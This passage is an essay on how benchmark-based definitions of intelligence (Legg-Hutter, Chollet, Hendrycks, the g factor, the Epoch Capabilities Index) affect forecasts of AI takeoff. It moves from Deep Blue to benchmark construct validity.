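# How benchmark-based definitions of intelligence shape forecasts of AI takeoff

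## Takeoff forecasts and the place of intelligence in them

*Takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far greater ability. Forecasters' guesses about its length range from months to decades, and many researchers doubt that it will happen. Forecasts of a short takeoff all assume that AI will become intelligent enough to speed up its own improvement. Forecasters who assume this have to say how to recognise that level of intelligence. People have mostly pointed to particular tasks, and for a long time the most popular choice was chess.

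In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the early chess programs, argued that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. This was a sensible guess at the time, because good players appear to plan, judge unfamiliar positions and learn from their losses, and nobody knew how to get good chess without those abilities. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match by 3½ to 2½.

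No takeoff followed Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. Deep Blue could only play chess, so designing a better version of it was still a job for IBM's engineers. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*, the builders say they won by "engineering" rather than by digging into the essence of human intelligence. The article also describes a cartoon in which a losing Kasparov shows his intelligence by finding another way to win. He kicks out the computer's power cord, and it goes dead.

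Experts agreed on the score but disagreed about what it meant. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two opinions. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan attributed the win to brute calculation, at 200 million positions a second. Simon, the same Simon as in 1958, wrote the other opinion with the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata, and they thought speed explained rather little. The machine had only doubled its speed since Kasparov beat it in 1996, which let it look ahead a fraction of a move further, yet the grandmasters who watched saw a different kind of play. Simon and Munakata credited better chess knowledge, above all a new ability to value the same piece differently in different kinds of position. Even so, they placed grandmaster chess near the top of the middle band on a three-band scale of difficulty for machines, some distance from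 the core of human intellect, and judged computers "still far behind people" in complex everyday environments.

Chess failed as a test in two ways. Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected that a machine could play well only by thinking more or less as people do, but Deep Blue played well by a different method. And even a machine that played exactly as Kasparov did could not have used that skill to build computers. The second failing matters more for takeoff, but it no longer applies in the same way, because the tasks that forecasters now watch are pieces of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Deep Blue's example therefore does not refute today's forecasts, but it is a reason to ask how the task chosen for each forecast bears on its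 conclusion.

### The vocabulary

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but that does not imply that a takeoff will follow.

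An *intelligence explosion*, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, is recursive self-improvement in which progress keeps getting faster. Chan and colleagues instead define an explosion by its size, as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The two definitions usually agree, but not always. If AI made research ten times faster once and the pace then held steady, three years of progress would fit into about four months. That would meet the size definition but not the first one, because progress would have stopped getting faster. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, uses a third wording, in which each generation of AI builds the next "faster and better than the last time" and growth becomes exponential. It reports that researchers remain divided over whether any of this is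 possible.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A language model alone only produces text. With a harness that runs its code, returns the error message and lets it try again, the same model can finish tasks it would otherwise fail, so a benchmark score measures the model and harness together. Deep Blue's opening book, a store of probably tens of thousands of game trees that its builders had prepared, was a little similar to a harness. One can count the book as part of the player, as Simon and Munakata did, or as outside help, and the player's apparent skill depends on that choice.

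### Ability, criterion, measure, benchmark

People arguing about machine intelligence often conflate four things, which chess can illustrate. Playing chess well is an *ability*. Beating the world champion in a match under tournament rules is a *criterion* for having that ability, a condition that a player either meets or fails. The Elo rating is a *measure* that gives each player a number based on results against other rated players, but somebody still has to choose the number at which mastery begins. A set of a few hundred positions with known best moves, with a point for each one the machine finds, is a *benchmark*, which samples the ability.

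Forecasts about AI research involve the same four things: an ability, a criterion, a measure and a benchmark. The ability is doing AI research. One criterion is the "Automated Coder", which the *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as a system that can replace the entire coding staff of a project to build advanced AI. One measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The benchmark is a suite of mostly software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. To get a first date for the Automated Coder, AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the model, extends the trend in time horizons and guesses (its own word) how long a horizon an Automated Coder would have. The full model adds a good deal to this, but the guess connects the measure to the criterion. More benchmark data can't replace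 the guess, because the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can replace a project's coding staff.

Each link can fail independently. A system may do well on the sample but poorly on the work the sample is supposed to represent, and Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks can fail to raise productivity in real work. A system may also meet the criterion but lack the ability people had in mind, as Deep Blue did if that ability was thinking like a person. Researchers can also adopt a measure and deliberately leave the criterion vague. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat intelligence as a continuum and say they therefore don't need to fix exactly where human-level AI ends and superintelligence begins. That is reasonable for a survey of possible routes, but a forecaster who wants to predict when AI will reach a given level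 has to define where that level begins.

### Where a criterion enters a forecast

A takeoff forecast needs a criterion or a measure in three places: at the start, in the quantity that grows, and at the end.

Takeoff starts when AI can do AI research, but forecasters describe that point very differently. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set one threshold, AI that can "meaningfully substitute for human research labour", and expect such AI to compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. AI Futures Project sets two thresholds, the Automated Coder and then the "Superhuman AI Researcher". The latter can automate all AI research and matches the best human researcher in research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

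People can accept the same figures on AI progress and still disagree about whether takeoff has started. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI at the AI company Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI carried out on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. On Ord's broad usage, the feedback loop was running well before these figures. Whether AI "meaningfully substitutes" for researchers at 26% is a matter of judgment. It has plainly not replaced all the coders or all the researchers.

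The second place is the quantity said to grow. One would expect it to be intelligence, and frequently it is something else. In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson and colleagues, as Ord describes it, AI can already do research as well as a human, and what grows is computational efficiency, the amount of such work that a given quantity of computing power can do. The arithmetic is simple. If *C* is the computing power that a company devotes to research and *A* is the efficiency of its AI, then its supply of AI labour is

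*L* = *C* × *A*

If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but each is no more intelligent than before. Ord points out that this models an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, rather than an actual intelligence explosion. He regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, not as refuted, because a real AI workforce could also work on becoming more intelligent. AI Futures Project chose a different quantity, research taste, because it expects taste to drive an explosion if there is one.

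The end point is superintelligence, and its definitions also differ in kind. AI Futures Project compares the machine with outstanding individuals. It defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that leads the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Measuring "twice" a gap requires a scale with equal steps, which chess ratings come close to providing but most cognitive tasks lack. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with organisations. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They also require breadth, and expressly exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo.

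Choosing a different start or end point changes the measured length of a takeoff even if nothing in the world changes. If AI replaces all coders in January 2031, matches the best human researcher in January 2033 and reaches somebody's definition of superintelligence in January 2034, takeoff lasts three years counted from the first milestone but only one year counted from the second. Definitions can shift forecast dates by much more. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by AI Futures Project, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another.

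### Two forecasters and one set of facts

Two forecasters can reach opposite verdicts on the same events if they choose different starting lines, growing quantities and end points. For example, an imaginary Forecaster A might take the starting line and the growing quantity from Davidson's model and the end point from Genewein and colleagues, while Forecaster B takes all three from AI Futures Project.

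| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting line | AI does AI research as well as a human | AI has the research taste of the best human researcher and can replace them all |
| Quantity that grows | Efficiency, and with it the number of AI researchers that the chips can run | Research taste |
| End point | A system, possibly made of millions of copies, that outperforms tens of thousands of experts | A system that leads the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional |

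Suppose that AI comes to match the best human researcher, so both forecasters agree that it has passed the starting point. Over the next year, the cost of running such a system falls to a hundredth, and the company runs a hundred times as many copies. Growth of this size is plausible. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, efficiency gains at even the present pace would produce it within months or years. They also calculate that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow as much. Suppose also that the copies choose experiments exactly as well as they did at the start.

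A sees a takeoff. The quantity A follows has risen a hundredfold, and superintelligence may be near, since Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A has to assume that the copies work well together, but researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and a million copies of one expert may share the same blind spots. B looks at the same company and sees a very large number of systems that each match the best human, but none that is better. The quantity B follows has not moved, so B concludes that the explosion has stalled, at least for now.

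The verdicts reverse if each new system is much better than the last at choosing experiments but costs so much more to run that the company can afford only a few. For B, this is rapid growth towards superintelligence, but A's measure of efficiency, the cost of having AI do work of a given standard, may hardly change.

A and B's disagreement about the past year seems to be over a word, and reporting efficiency and taste separately would settle it. They would still disagree about the coming year, because A extrapolates from efficiency and B from taste. A expects the larger workforce to find further efficiency gains, which will enlarge it again. B expects the extra workers to wait for the limited supply of chips they need for experiments, and to add little until they get better at choosing which experiments to run.

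## Definitions of intelligence and the question of a single scale

Forecaster A tracked efficiency and Forecaster B tracked research taste, so neither measured intelligence itself. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion, however, predict that intelligence will rise faster and faster. To check such a prediction, we need to know which of two systems is more intelligent, and preferably by how much. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) consider the usual graph of intelligence against time. If nobody can rank systems by intelligence, the graph must show the growth of something else.

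### Four definitions

The shortest definition comes from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who in 1923 identified intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter (2007) partly defend this definition in *Universal Intelligence*. If intelligence is an abstract ability that affects many kinds of performance, rather than the ability to do one thing, then pointing to the tests may be the most concrete description available. A person's scores also stay fairly stable over time and predict later academic success. But on Boring's definition, no intelligence test can be a bad one, because replacing the vocabulary questions with questions about cricket would simply change what intelligence is. *Construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures, would therefore always be perfect.

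Legg and Hutter themselves wanted a definition that would fit dogs, flies, robots and chatbots as well as people. They collected ten definitions from psychology and extracted a common core: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made it exact:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that turns everything it has observed and done so far into its next action.
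- *μ* is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
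- Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of just under a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should guess that 10 comes next, although one polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

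A poor agent can fail even in a simple environment. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest and get a small reward now, or climb and get nothing now but a larger reward on the next turn. An agent that looks only one step ahead keeps resting.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and describe Υ as a definition of intelligence rather than a test. The score also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language changes each environment's *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But a ten-bit change in *K* changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

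In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet objected to definitions of intelligence that count successes, because a system can be very skilled without being very intelligent. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the argument, developers can produce skill with enough training data, without necessarily producing any general capacity to reason. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His formula divides generalisation difficulty, which is how far the tasks differ from those the system practised on, by the sum of its priors and experience. *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts, whether from evolution or a programmer, and *experience* is the practice it gets. A system therefore scores higher if it learns to handle less familiar tasks with less prior knowledge and practice.

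Suppose a native Spanish speaker and a native Mandarin speaker pass the same Portuguese exam after a year of lessons. They are equally skilled, but the Mandarin speaker began with fewer useful priors and so, on this evidence, is the better learner. If the Spanish speaker had needed only two months, the comparison would depend on how many lessons growing up with Spanish replaces, and nobody has a good way to work that out. Chollet avoided this problem by comparing systems that start with similar priors. He designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to need little beyond what young children know about objects and numbers.

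In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI.

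| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, inferring rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
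| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one learns from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

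GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so its total score no longer represents the field, but its scores on individual abilities are still informative. It got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They say developers hide this deficit by giving the model very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, each time it starts work. They call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

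### A chess engine, a chimpanzee and a language model

| Definition | Chess engine | Chimpanzee | Current language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boring | Cannot take an IQ test | Cannot take a human IQ test, but can take tests designed for apes | Above the human average on IQ tests |
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Unknown, probably well above the engine | Unknown, probably well above the engine |
| Chollet | Near zero | Learns some skills from little practice | Many skills, from an enormous amount of training data |
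| Hendrycks and colleagues | Near zero | Low total, but probably some points for storing memories | 57 out of 100 for GPT-5 |

Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as an example of a system that would score very low on their measure of intelligence. It would earn a very high reward in the chess environment and almost nothing anywhere else, and chess carries little weight in the total because it takes many bits to describe. A program that only keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would score higher. They remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people stepped in to help it. Deep Blue also rates low under Chollet's definition, because its engineers supplied its skill and it acquired none by itself.

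The definitions give different results for the chimpanzee and the language model. Under Boring's definition, the result depends on the test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite work from 2024 in which language models already scored above the human average on IQ tests. A chimpanzee can't take those tests because it can't read the questions. Researchers can write tests for apes, but scores on an ape test and a human test don't fall on a single scale.

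A fair test is hard to devise even for apes, because nobody can explain the task to them. An animal that fails may have been unable to solve the problem or may never have discovered what the problem was. Legg and Hutter give the example of rats, which learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses. In *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, Colombo and Scarf (2020) found no differences in kind between the cognitive capacities of the nonhuman vertebrates they reviewed. They attributed apparent differences in kind to experimenters who had not allowed for the circumstances of testing, though they accept that species differ in degree.

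A chimpanzee would lose nearly all the points for general knowledge, reading and mathematics by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. It would presumably gain a few where GPT-5 has none, because it can remember the next day where it found fruit. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad abilities in a standard version of the underlying theory. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the six physical or sensory ones to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs, so climbing and grasping earn nothing. That choice is reasonable for software, but it excludes much of what an ape is good at.

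Chollet's definition could rank either the language model or the chimpanzee higher, depending on when one starts counting their experience. A language model shown three examples of an unfamiliar format will often produce a fourth, which looks like very efficient learning. It looks far less efficient if its training data is counted too. Calling that data a prior instead of experience makes no difference, since both are in the denominator. The chimpanzee has the same problem in principle, because its priors evolved over millions of years.

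Whether intelligence is defined as skill or as learning efficiency matters in practice for a takeoff forecast. A model that has absorbed the whole literature on machine learning has a lot of research skill, but whether it can make progress on a problem unlike anything in that literature depends on how efficiently it learns. A takeoff would presumably involve many such problems.

### One number, many weightings

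In theory, all four definitions can produce a number for a given system. Boring's definition gives a separate number for each test, Legg and Hutter's for each choice of programming language, and Chollet's for each range of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to a single usable scale, and their scores show how much the overall result depends on how the component scores are combined.

Hendrycks and colleagues give all ten domains equal weight and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They take the list of domains from a theory they can't revise to suit themselves, but they choose the weights and the rule for combining the scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, makes a similar criticism. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 instead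 of 57. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, on the grounds that a mind without memory is crippled whatever else it can do, GPT-5 and GPT-4 would both score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues have some sympathy with that reasoning. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

No choice of weights can put GPT-4 above GPT-5, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in all ten domains. Forecasters comparing generations of models that improve at nearly everything can therefore be fairly confident about their order, but much less confident about how far apart they are. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score rises only from 11 to 12 out of 20 if one counts just general knowledge and speed, but from 0 to 17 out of 30 if one counts just reasoning, vision and hearing.

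The choice of weights would matter less if all the abilities rose and fell together, because almost any average would then give much the same result. Since 1904, psychologists have been studying whether abilities do rise and fall together in people.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on nearly all the others. He proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, or general intelligence, to explain this.

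The modern way to look for *g* is to find the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

share = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, their first principal component accounts for 46% of the variance in scores. Correlations in real batteries are less uniform, but that figure is typical, and Krakauer reports 40–60% for human tests. He also reports that *g*, the general factor, predicts job performance, education and health, and that when researchers extract it from separately constructed batteries, the results correlate above 0.95. The choice of tests therefore matters little, provided that the tests are varied enough and the test-takers are human.

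Psychologists agree much less about why the tests correlate. Some attribute the correlations to one underlying capacity, such as processing speed or the efficiency of a particular brain network. Others think the tests draw on many separate processes, and that any two tests correlate because they share some of them. A third group thinks abilities help one another grow during childhood, as when a child who reads well picks up mathematics more easily. All three theories predict positive correlations and a large first component, so finding them doesn't show which theory is right. Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical regularity, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes it.

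*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* also points out that the factor describes how people in a population differ, not any one person. If everybody had exactly the same abilities, *g* would vanish because there would be no differences to explain, but nobody would be any less intelligent. For the same reason, a factor found in people may not exist in a different population. A person who does well on an IQ test will probably be good at many other things, because those abilities are correlated in people. They might not be correlated in language models, so a model with the same score might not be good at those other things.

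### The general factor in animals

Comparisons between species give only limited support to a single scale of intelligence. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and human toddlers. The chimpanzees did about as well as the toddlers on problems about the physical world, such as space, quantity and cause, but much worse on social problems, such as learning from a demonstration, and no single number describes that result well. If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, the toddlers should have done better on both kinds of problem.

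Individuals within a species may also differ along a general factor (*g*), as people do. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report signs of such a factor in pigeons and note similar earlier results for mice and several other birds. In such studies, the factor explains between 30% and 60% of the variation, according to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird. That is close to the human range, which might suggest that animals have much the same *g* as people.

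A much less encouraging 2020 meta-analysis by Poirier and colleagues found that, across many animal studies, tests correlated positively on average, but only weakly. The two findings can be reconciled, because the first component of a small battery can look fairly large even when the correlations are very weak. For five tests with a correlation of just 0.2, the formula above gives a share of 36%, compared with 20% for no correlation at all. The correlations are therefore a better guide to whether abilities go together. The bird study adds another reason for caution, because if several of the tests all depend on associative learning, they will correlate without any more general ability behind them.

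### The general factor in language models

Language models are in some ways easier to study than animals, since hundreds of them have been given the same tests. An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Most of the models were from the generation of GPT-3, and the study is now mainly of historical interest. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the data better than one: comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting the next word). Larger models did better on all three. Models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 29 models, the three-factor solution fitted the data rather poorly.

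Later studies mostly find one large factor. Krakauer cites work by Ilić and Gignac on 591 models, in which a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In his own analysis of 19 models on five well-known benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90%. That is far more than in people, but the figure is inflated because the sample mixes older and newer models. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2023 at almost everything, just as a ten-year-old beats a five-year-old, and this raises every correlation. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell to 77%, so date explains only part of the factor.

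Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened. Its share on a set of four benchmarks was 92% among models from the year to March 2024, and 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. If this decline held up, it would matter a good deal for forecasts, but the 64% is based on only four models, and Krakauer calls his results provisional.

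His evidence for specialised abilities underneath the general factor also needs careful reading, because the average correlation is weak evidence of trade-offs. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally forces each model's remainders to add up to about zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, even if only noise is left. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science questions (+0.59), as did school arithmetic with writing short programs (+0.53), while arithmetic and the science questions had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). So there may well be two clusters, something like hard reasoning and fluent execution.

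Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared a wider range of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. A model's score on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its coding score nearly as well as its score on another mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI also warns that these correlations may partly reflect release dates, because models released years apart will differ on almost any task.

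### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Because of high correlations like these, Epoch AI combined nearly 40 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index addresses the problem that benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Once the best models all score 95% on a test, it no longer distinguishes them, and older models have no results on the newer, harder tests. A plain average would therefore compare models that took different tests.

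Epoch AI instead gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale, together with a slope, *s*, that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score then follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. The first ten-point gain in capability adds 38 percentage points and the second adds 10, which is why raw scores seem to stall near the top of a test. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. Two models that have not been run on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

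Scores on Epoch AI's index have meaning only relative to one another. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as Celsius set his using the freezing and boiling points of water. It puts Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162, so by this measure Fable 5's lead over GPT-5 is a bit more than half of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and that score can change when Epoch AI adds data about other models.

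The index is a fairly good single scale for language models, but it can't be used to compare them with the chess engine or the chimpanzee, since neither could take the tests. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field. People are also hard to place on the scale, because some tasks are trivial for a person and hard for a model, while others are the reverse, so a single difficulty rating for each task can't fit both.

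### What remains after the first factor

A single number can be fitted to each model even if one number is not enough to describe it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what such a number misses. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight results, and filled in missing scores from similar cases. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weight to all its leading benchmarks. This is much less than Krakauer's 90%, but probably a fairer estimate, because the data included tests of video understanding and computer use as well as the usual mathematics and coding.

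A second component had borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at *agentic* tasks, which require many steps of independent action, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, which gave the component its name, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest. This fits what people generally understand to be the priorities of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

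Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude pattern is a little evidence for the contingent explanation, because it suggests that concentrating on agentic coding doesn't also make a company's models outstanding at mathematics. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which they would hardly need if improvement in one area spread to all the others.

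### The case against a linear model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a ladder from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. But they deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without arbitrary choices, because there are many possible goals and environments and no correct way to list or weight them. If Model X rates a system at 3.56, they argue, an equally plausible Model Y will always give a very different result.

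Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think humans are a natural standard for general intelligence. People do well on the surface of the Earth but badly in the deep sea, and they can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so it's unclear why humans rather than apes should be the standard for AGI. An AI has a different architecture and history from any animal, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect it to have "strange intelligence", a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes in the same field.

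They apply this to sceptics and enthusiasts alike. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle doesn't show that AI lacks general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody takes that as proof that people lack it. Enthusiasts, likewise, can't infer broad ability from a high score on an IQ test.

The argument about weights is sound, and the changing totals for GPT-5 illustrate it, but it does not rule out every comparison. If one system is better than another at everything of interest, it scores higher under any weighting. Superintelligence in the usual sense, AI that far exceeds people in virtually all domains, would be an example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is less likely than a very capable one with gaps, but that is a prediction about AI and doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale.

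The evidence against a single scale of intelligence is weakest for people. The psychologist Howard Gardner claimed that different intellectual skills correlate poorly, but the positive correlations between mental tests are among the best-established findings in psychology. The evidence is stronger for differences between species, where Herrmann's study of apes and toddlers supports it. Language models seem to fall between these two cases. Their abilities correlate strongly so far, but perhaps only because their developers want them to.

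Krakauer's distinction between the two kinds of *g* suggests a defense of the single scale, which is that a common factor can predict well without being a single mechanism. A consumer price index has no single cause, and its weights for bread and rent are partly arbitrary. But prices tend to rise together, so someone who knows the index can make a decent guess at next year's rent. Similarly, a model's ECI value gives a decent guess at its score on a benchmark it hasn't yet taken, whether the world is deep or contingent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel leave room for this, since they say that a single scale throws away a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", and in today's models those correlations mostly aren't weak.

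A forecaster can therefore use the index to predict next year's benchmark scores without taking a view on what intelligence is. To predict a takeoff with it, the correlations must hold even if developers change how they build AI. The correlations arose while companies were trying to improve everything at once, but a company that is automating its own research has reason to train hardest on the skills that speed up that research. In a deep world, the gains would spread, and research taste would improve along with coding. In a contingent world, the company might get AI that codes far better but chooses experiments no better than before, and an index that pools dozens of benchmarks might show only a modest rise.

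## What a benchmark score shows about ability

Any fault in the benchmark scores behind Epoch AI's index carries over into the index. A score measures how many tasks a system got right in a particular test, and inferring ability from it requires assumptions, any of which could be false.

Suppose a model repairs 80% of the faulty programs in a benchmark, and a reader concludes that it could repair about 80% of the faults a professional programmer deals with. The reader is assuming that the model worked out the repairs. It may instead have remembered them because its training data included the answers, in which case researchers call the benchmark *contaminated*. The reader is also assuming that the grading was correct, that the benchmark's faults are a fair sample of a programmer's, and that the model will use the same harness at work as in the test.

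The choice of tasks can greatly change a score, even on an otherwise sound test. Hernández-Orallo and Steffen discuss the example of addition in *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*. Nobody can do every possible addition, because some have too many digits to finish. Suppose a system can add numbers of up to five digits but fails at anything longer. It scores 90% on a test with nine short sums for every long one and 50% on a test with equal numbers of each, although its ability is the same. Hernández-Orallo therefore prefers to describe an ability by the highest difficulty a system can handle, here five digits, because that predicts success on the next sum whatever the mix of sums in the test. This method requires ranking tasks by difficulty, which is fairly easy for sums and much harder for research problems.

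### Construct validity in 445 benchmarks

Researchers developed the idea of construct validity for traits like personality, which a tester can't measure directly. A manufacturer can check a new thermometer against one known to be accurate, but nobody has a trusted measure of reasoning to check a reasoning benchmark against. The benchmark's designer therefore has to argue that the tasks follow from the definition of reasoning and that the scoring follows from the tasks.

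Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well designers do this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and automatic screening cut these to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected and examined 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

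Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their tasks from whatever data was easiest to get. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest often can't tell a real lead from luck. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true success rate of 70% will usually score between 64% and 76%, so two models that score four points apart may be equally good.

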